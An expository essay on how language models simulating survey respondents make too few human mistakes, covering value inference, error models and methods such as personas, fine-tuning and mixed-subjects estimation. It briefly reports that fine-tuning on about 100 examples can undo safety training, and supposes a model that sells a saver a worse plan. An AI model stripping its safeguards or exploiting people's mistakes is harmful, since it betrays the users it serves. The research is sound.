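An alternative reward model gives each output a mean and a variance, so it can represent a reply that some people love and others dislike. It predicted which output annotators preferred as accurately as a standard reward model, but its scores of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 are still modest. It also has to learn the variance from several people's labels for the same pair, and it can't do that with labels from an AI judge that gives the same verdict every time.

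## Inferring human values with a model that expects too few mistakes

Training a reward model on preference labels is one kind of value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, statements or judgments. An AI system could then act on those wants in situations that no label covers. But choices also depend on beliefs and slips. Someone who refuses a savings plan may want to keep the money at hand, may think the plan pays less than it does, or may have ticked the wrong box. To infer what the person wants, an observer needs a model of human error, made up of assumptions about the person's beliefs and slips. An observer with a hyper-accurate picture of people expects too few errors and will mistake some errors for wishes.

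### The noisy-rational model

Most researchers start from the noisy-rational model, whose general formula is:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The parameter β stands for how reliably people choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β rises they come closer to always picking the best option. It is the most popular model of imperfect choice in this field, as Chan, Critch and Dragan note in *Human irrationality* (2021). With two options and a β of 1, it is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula for preference labels. An observer can work backwards from choices to values in the same way as from labels to rewards, except that the result is now divided by β:

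value(A) − value(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B) / β

Suppose 30% of people take a savings plan and 70% refuse it. With β = 1, the inferred value of the plan is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 relative to refusing. Now suppose that people underrate the plan's return by an amount worth 1.5 units to them. To someone who knew the return, the plan would be worth −0.85 + 1.5 = +0.65, and 66% of informed people would take it. An observer who assumes that everyone knew the return gets the sign wrong, and a system that acted on this conclusion would steer people away from a plan most of them would want if they knew the return. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Inferring values with a language model whose simulated savers nearly all understand compound interest, like those in the European survey described earlier, risks this mistake.

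The observer can also be wrong about how reliably people choose. Suppose 70% choose A and 30% choose B. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a gap in value of 0.85, while one who assumes β = 4, and so expects more reliable choices, infers a gap of only 0.21. The second observer expects few people to choose a much worse option, so it concludes that B must be almost as good as A. Expecting too few mistakes therefore makes preferences look weaker than they are. Simulated annotators who make too few mistakes have the opposite effect. In the earlier example they choose A 98% of the time, which raises the inferred gap at β = 1 to 3.89.

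The two errors can cancel out, since 3.89 divided by 4 is 0.97, close to the correct 0.85. But this is luck, because the earlier pair, on which people split 95 to 5, would also come out at 0.97 instead of 2.94.

A β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere doesn't change the inferred order of people's preferences. But it does harm when a system has to weigh an inferred preference against something it measures in another way, such as a fee or a health risk. A β that is too high also makes the observer overconfident. Suppose someone prefers either tea or coffee by one unit, the observer has no idea which, and the person takes coffee once. At β = 1, the probability that they prefer coffee rises from 50% to 73%. At β = 4, it rises to 98%, so if a tea drinker pressed the wrong button, the observer would be almost certain that they prefer coffee. Language models do seem to overestimate β, at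 least for gambles, where GPT-4o expected people to follow expected value far more often than they do.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

A bias produces the same mistake repeatedly, so its effects don't cancel out over many choices as random slips tend to. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A noisy-rational observer can wrongly conclude that this person values smoking and still predict their behaviour very well.

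Evans and colleagues built an observer that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together. It still uses the noisy-rational formula, but the values in that formula can reflect false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts for only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person prefers the $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

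The researchers applied this to people walking to lunch on a small map. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a vegetarian café is worth 10 and a doughnut shop is worth 7. The café is four steps away, and the route passes the shop after three. At the start, the walker values the café at 10/5 = 2 and the doughnuts at 7/4 = 1.75, and so heads for the café. At the shop door, the walker values the doughnuts at 7 and the café at 10/2 = 5, and so goes into the shop. Someone who foresees this temptation takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer whose model leaves out temptation can explain that detour only as noise or as a preference for longer walks.

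In one test, a walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A standard observer inferred a preference for doughnuts. The observer that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The human result is weak support because its 7-point margin of error includes an even split. The walkers were also invented and had no true preferences, so the inferences could be checked only against other people's opinions. If people expect one another to be more rational than they are, as Liu, Geng and colleagues argue, human judges are a doubtful standard. Evans and colleagues themselves say the field should develop alternatives.

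False beliefs can explain the same detour. If a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. People often recognize a goal from a failed attempt. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, gives a program this ability by modelling people who plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists several other methods that try to separate a person's goals from mistaken beliefs about the results of their actions.

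Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because it makes all mistakes more likely, not just the ones people tend to make. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises a related objection, that lowering β for a whole scenario in which people tend to be biased also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

Chan and colleagues measured how a wrong model of people's mistakes affects inferences about what they want. They simulated decision makers with known preferences and one bias each, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an illusion of control, and had an observer infer the preferences from the behaviour. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one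 that assumed noisy rationality.

They also found that mistakes can reveal preferences that rational behaviour hides. In a simulation of motorway driving, a driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, which differed in how much speed mattered. A far-sighted driver merged between two other cars whichever set it had, so the observer learned almost nothing, and the probability it gave to the correct set stayed at about 25%. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. An observer who knew the driver was short-sighted gave the correct set a probability of about 50% (as a geometric mean). Every bias they tried, except one modelled on prospect theory, was more revealing than perfect rationality at some strength. A hyper-rational simulation would make the short-sighted drivers behave rationally, which would remove the evidence of what they care about. These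 results all come from simulations, though, and an observer of real people would first have to discover which biases they have.

Some people make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) examine what an observer can learn from such people's choices. If the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time, then in the simplest setting the observer can do well by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best option. But no method can reliably determine how much better it is than the others. To recover those differences, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the viewer's choices settle into the noisy-rational pattern with a known β. Likewise, the sizes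 of the preferences in the savings example could not have been inferred from the choices without assuming a value for β.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

Better data would not remove the need for such assumptions. Paul Christiano's *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* describes an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of experiences. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem but considers it wide open. Interviewing the person wouldn't help, because the table already contains everything they would say.

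Christiano argues that a system that predicts a person perfectly can imitate them, mistakes included, but can't do better than they do. To do better, it has to drop some of the person's behaviour and keep the rest, and the model of error determines which parts to drop. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, can't produce a model of error, because accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

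Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a mathematical result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour π and contains all the person's rationality and bias:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to find p and R. Take someone who always refuses the savings plan:

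| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the plan | Picks what they want most | Refuses |
| To have the plan | Picks what they want least | Refuses |
| Has no preference | Refuses whatever they want | Refuses |

The general proof combines any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. This combination fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function. If the observer then acts on a reward function only because it fits, the outcome can be at least half as bad for what the person really wants as the worst that any course of action could produce.

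Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the empty ones in the last two rows. They define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce π, since running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. But a programmer who already has π needs only a few more lines to write "does π whatever the wants are" or "wants exactly what π does, and nothing else". These explanations are therefore about as simple as any that fit.

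Reversing someone's values is also easy. Put a minus sign in front of the reward function and have the planner look for the worst option instead of the best. The behaviour is unchanged, the program is hardly any longer, and the person now hates everything they seemed to love. (All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a strange language that made the right answer the shortest, but would have to know the right answer first.)

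Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would call reasonable is more complex than the empty ones. For example, it would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's own judgments may change. Yet people often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

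The theorem limits what correcting hyper-accuracy could achieve, but it doesn't make value learning hopeless, because nobody seriously believes that savers pick what they want least. Even if researchers removed the distortion completely, so that simulated people refused the savings plan 70% of the time as real people do, the simulation wouldn't show which refusals were mistakes. Realistic simulated choices are better evidence than unrealistic ones, but researchers still need a theory of error to infer values from them.

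### How wrong a model of people can be

Any such theory will be imperfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model of people can lead to a large error in inferring what they want. They measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people do and what the model predicts for people with the same wants.

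In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in what the person is inferred to want. For any task with a continuous range of actions, Hong and colleagues could construct a person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred wants is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because the person deviates from the model only at the exact actions that the observer happens to see.

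With a further condition, the error has a limit. The condition, strong log-concavity, excludes abrupt changes in how behaviour depends on wants. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more attractive to them. The constant c below measures how strongly the condition holds:

expected squared error in wants ≤ (2/c) × divergence

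The limit on the squared error falls as the model of people improves, which is encouraging, but it can still allow large errors. For a noisy-rational choice between two options with β = 1, c can't exceed 0.25, so the divergence is multiplied by at least 8. In the savings example, 30% of people take the plan, while an observer who knew their wants but thought them well informed would predict 66%. The divergence is 0.27, which allows a squared error of more than 2. The observer's actual error was 1.5 units, or 2.25 when squared, which was enough to make a good plan look bad.

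The divergence is 1.27 when a simulator expects 98% of people to answer a question correctly and only half do. That is nearly five times as large as in the savings example, so hyper-accuracy is a large error by this measure.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten human players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers began with an observer that assumed near-perfect flying and gradually mixed real human flying into its model. As they did, the estimated position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the estimate badly wrong.

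The researchers could check the observer's answer because they had placed the pad themselves, but nobody can look up what a saver really wants. The theorems also assume that the correct model of people would lead to a single correct set of wants, which sets aside the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The study therefore supports improving models of human error where researchers have some independent way of knowing people's goals, but it gives less guidance where those goals are in doubt.

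### Whether the missing mistakes are a defect

Some people would not want an AI system to reproduce human error. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that people's choices are not a sufficient guide to their values, partly because the preferences behind them can be misinformed. Many philosophers have looked instead to informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who wants to drink what is in a glass but would stop wanting to if he learned that it was poison. A helpful assistant would not hand him the glass just because he reached for it. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), an AI system guided by informed and rational preferences would be expected to avoid many errors. If the goal is to infer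 informed preferences, simulating savers who understand interest might be more useful than surveying savers who don't.

The savings example only partly supports this argument. If 66% of informed people would take the plan, the 30% found among real people is a poor guide to their informed preferences. But simulated people are often too unanimous as well as too knowledgeable. If 98% of them took the plan, the simulation would be 32 points too high, hardly better than the real survey, which is 36 points too low. It would also hide the third of informed people who still refuse, who may need the money next month however well they understand interest.

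Researchers could test the argument by explaining the facts to a randomly chosen half of their participants and comparing a simulation with both halves. If the simulation matched the informed half, its errors about uninformed people would in a sense be improvements. The comparisons described so far used people as they are, so they can't show whether the argument is right.

They do show that the changes aren't limited to facts. The opponents of all abortion missing from Pew's synthetic sample, and many of the vaccine refusers missing from the digital twins, may hold their positions for moral reasons rather than because they lack information. A developer who treated every difference from human answers as a corrected mistake would be making normative assumptions without noticing.

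Some philosophers also criticize the appeal to informed preferences. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. According to Murphy (1999), one of Sobel's reasons is that the limitations such theories remove are part of what enables us to value things as we do. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead. Murphy reports her objection that the desires of such an idealized self might have no authority over the actual person. These criticisms are much stronger against a theory of what makes a whole life go well than against telling a saver what interest rate a plan pays, because the saver can benefit from knowing the rate without surveying every possible life.

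A more practical objection is that facts don't determine aims. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harm to oneself or others. Loeb's thirsty man stops wanting the glass when he learns that it contains poison, but a murderer would want it more. A system that corrected both men's beliefs would still have to find out what each of them wanted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences only as evidence of people's values, norms and reasons. If that is right, a simulation that corrects people's answers alters that evidence before anyone has interpreted it.

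The other main argument for calling the missing mistakes a defect is that a system that can't predict mistakes will misread people's choices. The savings example shows how serious this can be. In the noodle shop example, it also limits practical help, because an assistant that assumes the walker knows the shop is closed has no reason to mention it.

But a model that doesn't reproduce a human mistake when it plays a person may still be able to predict the mistake when asked what percentage of people make it. A system could use these estimates to interpret people's choices instead of simulating people, although the estimates are better on some subjects than on others. The objection is therefore strong against any system that learns values from simulated respondents, and weaker against one that asks for estimates on subjects where researchers have checked them.

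Both sides are right about different tasks. A system needs to know what a savings plan pays to advise a saver well, but it also needs to know what the saver thought the plan paid to understand why they refused it. A competent financial adviser keeps track of both, and an AI system can too. A model's failure to reproduce human mistakes is a defect if the system has no other source of information about what people get wrong, but it is harmless if the system only has to give correct advice. The absence of those mistakes is never enough by itself to show what informed people would want.

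### Simulation and the model's own values

An over-accurate simulation doesn't show that a model has alien values, even if its answers are very unlike a person's. It also doesn't show that the model has good values, even if the simulated people are well informed and sensible. When a model answers 660 °C on behalf of Ms. Huang, it isn't choosing between helping her and harming her. The test measures how well a model reproduces other people's answers, not which outcomes the model would promote if it were acting for itself.

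Among people, too, the ability to predict mistakes has little to do with good intentions. A devoted teacher may have forgotten what it is like not to understand fractions and be surprised by the same mistake every year, while a swindler makes a living by predicting which mistakes people will make. A language model that learned to reproduce human error perfectly would have a skill useful for both teaching and swindling.

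Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies when the observer is a researcher and the subject is a language model. A model may give too many correct answers because it knows little about human error, or because its training rewarded correct answers regardless of whom it was simulating. Either explanation could hold whether the model's aims are good or bad. Researchers would learn more about those aims from a situation in which the model knows that someone is mistaken and can act on it, for example by telling the saver the true return or by selling them a worse plan.

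## Methods for bringing human error back

To understand why people refuse a savings plan, an AI system needs simulated people who make realistic mistakes. Researchers have tried to restore these mistakes by making a model's answers more random, writing more varied personas, and training the model on people's responses. They can also leave the simulation unchanged and correct its totals with a small human sample. Most tests of these methods have used questions about opinions, so there is little evidence yet that any simulation method restores factual errors.

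### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest thing to change. At temperature T, the software draws answers with these probabilities, where pᵢ is the model's original probability for answer i:

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely answers come up more often. But it has no way of favouring the particular wrong answers that people give. In the savings question, where the correct answer is €2,420, everyone who ignores compound interest arrives at the same wrong answer, €2,400. Suppose that 45% of people answer correctly, 40% say €2,400 and the rest name one of ten other sums. A hyper-accurate model gives 97% to the correct answer, 2% to €2,400 and 0.1% to each of the other sums. Raising the temperature has this effect:

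| | €2,420 | €2,400 | Ten other sums combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Model, temperature 2 | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Model, temperature 3 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

At a temperature of 3, the share of correct answers is almost exactly the same as among people, and the total variation distance has fallen from 0.52 to 0.29. But the simple-interest mistake is still far too rare, and nearly half of the sample gives sums that few people would. Raising the temperature further doesn't help, because the probabilities then approach about 8% for each of the twelve answers. The probability of €2,400 never rises much above 12% at any temperature.

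Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers test different temperatures and choose the one with the lowest total variation distance. The example shows the risk of relying on that measure alone. Their more promising idea is to use a high temperature when generating a simulated person's general features and a lower one for the details. The simulated people would then differ from one another, but each would remain consistent. A high temperature at the answering stage makes each person inconsistent, much as AlpacaFarm's random reversals added noise to preference labels without imitating real disagreement.

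### Personas that differ in stable ways

Bang and colleagues put variety into the persona prompt because ordinary demographic personas gave political opinions that were too consistent. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers. Political scientists have long argued that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and that only those who follow politics closely hold a consistent set.

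Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person three extra traits, which a program draws at random and then keeps fixed:

- The first is interest in politics, which is high for 25% of people, moderate for 35% and low for 40%.
- The second is a rating of how important each of six values is to the person, such as tradition or security.
- The third is a set of departures from the usual views of the person's own party. Highly engaged people have none, while people with little interest in politics depart from the party line on about four issues in five.

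The researchers then make each persona's answers less random, using the temperature formula with T at 0.15. This turns a 60/40 split between two answers into 94/6, so a persona asked again will usually repeat its first answer. Finally, they adjust the sample to match published survey totals within each party.

The researchers tested the method on three American political surveys with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Among other things, they measured how far the correlations between simulated answers were from those between real ones. With Qwen on the first survey, the new personas had an error of 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. Most of the other persona types could be made about as consistent as people, but their errors then rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. When the researchers compared methods at 90% of human consistency, the new personas had the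 lowest error in all six combinations of model and survey.

Consistency matters for studies that survey the same people twice. Over ten days, real respondents moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the new personas and 14.9% to 18.1% for the alternatives. A simulated panel built on the alternatives would therefore show opinion changes that never happened. Adding hobbies and daily routines in the same format gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the improvement.

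The method worked less well with other models. Gemma's personas almost never changed sides (0.4% of cases). The researchers could not sharpen the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol because they had no access to them, and after the adjustment for party totals the new personas did worse than an alternative (2.22 compared with 1.91). Simulated people also overreacted to news-style messages about government spending. The messages shifted real opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but they shifted the opinions of Qwen's new personas by 0.39 to 0.48 and those of ordinary demographic personas by 0.64.

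None of this involved questions with a correct answer. One could adapt the method by giving each persona a fixed set of knowledge gaps. But models often use facts that the prompt says a person lacks, and even the profiles of real survey answers in the European savings study only partly restored the mistakes. The final adjustment would be little help either, because a researcher would need to know the human share of correct answers already in order to match it. That researcher might still use the simulation to study who knows what, if the right personas made the mistakes.

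### Training on people's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new examples. If the examples are people's responses, the training rewards the model for predicting what a person said, whether or not the person was correct. Centaur showed that this can work for psychology experiments. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried it on a wider range of topics in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

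The SocSci210 dataset contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The experiments come from an American programme that runs studies on nationally representative samples. An AI agent wrote code to convert each study's files into a standard form consisting of a person's demographic details, what the person read, the question and the answer. It succeeded for 210 of 321 studies. In one study, participants read about a student who would finish university without debt and rated how likely they would be to recommend that she study history.

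The researchers trained two small models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured the match with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, as a fraction of the scale's length, that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if half of the simulated answers on a scale from 1 to 5 are 3 where the corresponding people answered 4, and the rest match, the distance is 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125. They also scored how close each prediction was to the individual's own answer.

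| | Distance from human distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the scale | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, given five people's answers to a similar question | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| The same model, asked to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Human answers, resampled | 0.125 | |

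The last row is the average distance between the real answers and random samples drawn from them, which is about as close as a simulation can be expected to get. Before fine-tuning, Qwen was no closer to the human distribution than an even spread of answers. Fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap to the resampled answers. But asking the original model to reason first closed about half of it, so the benefit of training on 170 experiments was smaller than it appears from the before-and-after comparison.

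Fine-tuning also made predictions of individuals less accurate, but this is less of a failure than it sounds, because a model can score higher by bunching its answers in the middle. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of ten men of the same age answering on a scale from 0 to 2, five of whom answer 0, two 1 and three 2. A model that always predicts 1 is off by 0.8 on average, for an accuracy of 60%. A model that draws its answers from the men's true distribution is off by 0.92 on average, for an accuracy of 54%. GPT-4o did bunch its answers, with a standard deviation of 0.154 on a scale of length 1, compared with 0.192 for people. The other fine-tuned model, based on Llama 3 8B, had almost the human spread, at 0.195.

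Results were much better when the training data came from the same experiments as the test. When researchers held back some of an experiment's conditions (the different texts that participants read), fine-tuning with written reasoning reduced Llama's distance from 0.219 to 0.063, lower than the 0.090 for resampled human answers. When they held back some of the questions instead, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.114. Adding more participants to the training data made little difference after the first 10%.

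This pattern suggests that a model learns more about how people answer a particular question than about how they answer in general. If the same is true of factual errors, a model trained on people's answers about compound interest would reproduce the simple-interest mistake but might still give the correct melting point of aluminium. The random forest that did best on the savings question had also learned from people's answers to that question.

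SocSci210 can't settle this. Kolluri and colleagues report no separate result for questions with a correct answer, and the Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on which answer is correct. The participants were all American, and every question had either two options or a rating scale, so none let a person give an unexpected wrong figure. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the researchers expect larger ones to improve more.

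Fine-tuning might not require a large dataset. Anthis and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on 100 examples or fewer can undo a model's safety training, and they propose using it in a similar way to weaken the effects of post-training on a simulation. They also discuss steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations directly, for example to make a simulated person more conservative. Some studies have found that these vectors have limited effects or harmful side effects, and Anthis and colleagues recommend caution until there is more testing.

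### Correcting the totals with a human sample

The remaining method combines a human sample with a larger synthetic one and treats the human answers as the standard, without trying to make the simulated people more realistic. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose it in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. They use prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method for combining a few real measurements with many predictions.

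A researcher surveys n people and simulates a digital twin of each. The researcher also simulates N further people from the same population whom nobody has surveyed. Writing y for a person's answer and f for a simulated one, the corrected estimate is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average of the large synthetic sample. The second is the average difference between the surveyed people and their own twins, which estimates the simulation's bias.

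Suppose that 80% of 10,000 synthetic respondents answer a factual question correctly. Of 500 surveyed people, 50% answer correctly, while 78% of their synthetic twins do. The average difference is −28 points, so the estimate is 80 − 28 = 52%. This is higher than the survey's 50% because the twins did slightly worse than the large synthetic sample, which suggests that the survey happened to include a few too many people unlikely to know the answer.

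Over-accuracy doesn't bias this estimate. If simulated people are right 30 points too often, the first term is 30 points too high, the second is 30 points too low on average, and the errors cancel. The researcher doesn't have to assume that the simulation is accurate. But the surveyed people must be a random sample of the population that the synthetic respondents represent, the model must not have been trained on the survey answers, and the researcher must use the same model and prompt for both groups.

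The correction applies only to the question that people answered. Since the surplus of correct answers varied widely between Pew's questions, people's answers about NATO can't correct the results for a question about the First Amendment. For a question that people answered, the same formula can also correct the share who give each wrong answer or say they don't know. If nobody in the synthetic sample says €2,400, the corrected share is the share in the human sample.

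In that case the synthetic respondents add no information. How much they add in general depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. A refined version of the method multiplies the twins' contribution by a factor λ:

estimate = ȳ + λ(f̄ for the N further people − f̄ for the n twins)

Here a bar marks an average. With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulation. If the researcher chooses λ well, the result is at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. For an average, the best λ makes the combined data as precise as a purely human sample of this size:

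n / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

If synthetic respondents' answers have a correlation of 0.3 with those of their human counterparts, even an unlimited number of them helps only as much as adding 10% more people. The equivalent increase is 33% at a correlation of 0.5 and 96% at 0.7. The twins studied by Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.2, which would be equivalent to adding 4% more people.

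*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the method has saved in practice. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. If the formula for an average is a fair guide here, the simulated and human decisions had a correlation of about 0.35, and adding more simulated decisions would never raise the equivalent number of human decisions above roughly 11,400. Other researchers gained up to 14% in two large social surveys.

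Hyper-accuracy can reduce the saving to almost nothing. Suppose 52% of people and 98% of their twins answer correctly, as in Pew's question about freedom of the press. So few twins answer wrongly that the correlation between people's and twins' answers is at most 0.15, even if every twin who answers wrongly represents a person who also did. Adding the twins would then make a survey of 500 people as precise as a survey of 511 at most. If every twin answered correctly, the simulation would add nothing, because the corrected estimate would equal the share of surveyed people who answered correctly.

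The gains can be larger when the predictions are better. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a software guide by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), works through an experiment with a budget of $5,000, in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The budget would pay for 1,000 people alone. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, which would be about as precise as 1,900 people and would still put 97% of the budget toward human responses. The data are invented, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, well above what researchers have usually found for individuals.

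An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a particular sample. In the guide's first example, the true effect of a persuasive message is 0.3. The estimate from the 200 human participants alone is 0.50, and the six corrected estimates range from about 0.15 to 0.37.

Hullman and colleagues give several reasons for the small savings so far. Models don't predict people very accurately, the statistical methods are still improving, and people are inherently hard to predict, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. They also ask whether researchers who have already surveyed enough people to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied with the human data alone. For most studies of public knowledge, the answer is probably yes. Hullman and colleagues suggest that the extra complexity may be worthwhile when precision matters a great deal and participants are expensive,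 as in trials of health interventions.

### Trusting a simulation without new human data

Researchers use synthetic respondents largely to avoid surveying people, so a method that always requires a survey is much less useful to them. Anthis and colleagues argue that this requirement could eventually be relaxed. They identify five problems with current simulations: too little diversity, bias for or against some groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike mechanisms, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable, partly because most studies have used only a few of the available methods and partly because models keep improving.

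Their best evidence is a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, which asked models to predict the effects found in 70 preregistered American experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects, adjusted for measurement error, was 91% for GPT-4, 84% for ordinary people who made the same predictions, and 25% and −9% for two versions of GPT-3. Anthis and colleagues propose that researchers publicly register a simulation's predictions before collecting human data. After enough successes in one kind of study, other researchers could rely on simulations of such studies with more confidence, at least for exploratory work.

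The study by Hewitt and colleagues provides little evidence about hyper-accuracy, however. The researchers asked models to forecast how people would respond, which models do better than acting as respondents. The study also concerned the effects of treatments, and a model can predict many of those well while misjudging how much people know to begin with. When a treatment teaches people something, though, that misjudgment distorts the predicted effect. If an explanation of compound interest raises the share of correct answers from 42% to 70%, a simulation in which 98% are right before the explanation can show an improvement of at most two percentage points.

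Hullman and colleagues reply that success on some studies can't guarantee success on the next. A researcher would first have to rule out that the model had seen the earlier studies during training, which is hard when the training data are secret. The model's errors would also have to be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. In one simulation they cite, even labels that were 90% accurate produced estimates that were off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Errors about knowledge are especially likely to cause this problem, since a model that makes everyone well informed is most wrong about the least informed people. Hullman and colleagues add that anyone who could show that the errors were harmless would already know enough about people to do without the simulation.

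They also doubt the more modest claim that simulations are ready for pilot studies. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. Suppose a model with both of these rates screens 100 ideas for experiments, 10 of which would work. It would approve about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones, so about one in ten approved ideas would work, the same as before the screening. This is close to a worst case, because both rates are the highest reported and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. Still, it weakens the argument that false leads do little harm in a pilot, since each one can lead to an expensive human study.

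The critics have the better argument for any study that needs to know how many people are right about something. Nobody has yet shown that a simulation can supply that number reliably for new questions. Hullman and colleagues describe a compromise that needs less human data than a full survey. The researcher lists every scenario of interest in advance and tests a random selection of them on people. With a bank of 400 knowledge questions, for example, a researcher could ask a human sample 40 of them, chosen at random, and measure the simulation's average error on those 40. That average is a fair estimate of the error across the whole bank, even if the model has memorized some of the questions. It tells the researcher whether the typical error is small enough to accept, but not which of the other 360 answers are wrong.

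A synthetic sample's wrong answers may also be more informative than its right ones. Pew's synthetic respondents did worse than people on only one question, and only slightly, so a question that many of them miss is probably hard for people too. A survey designer could reasonably treat it as hard before testing it.
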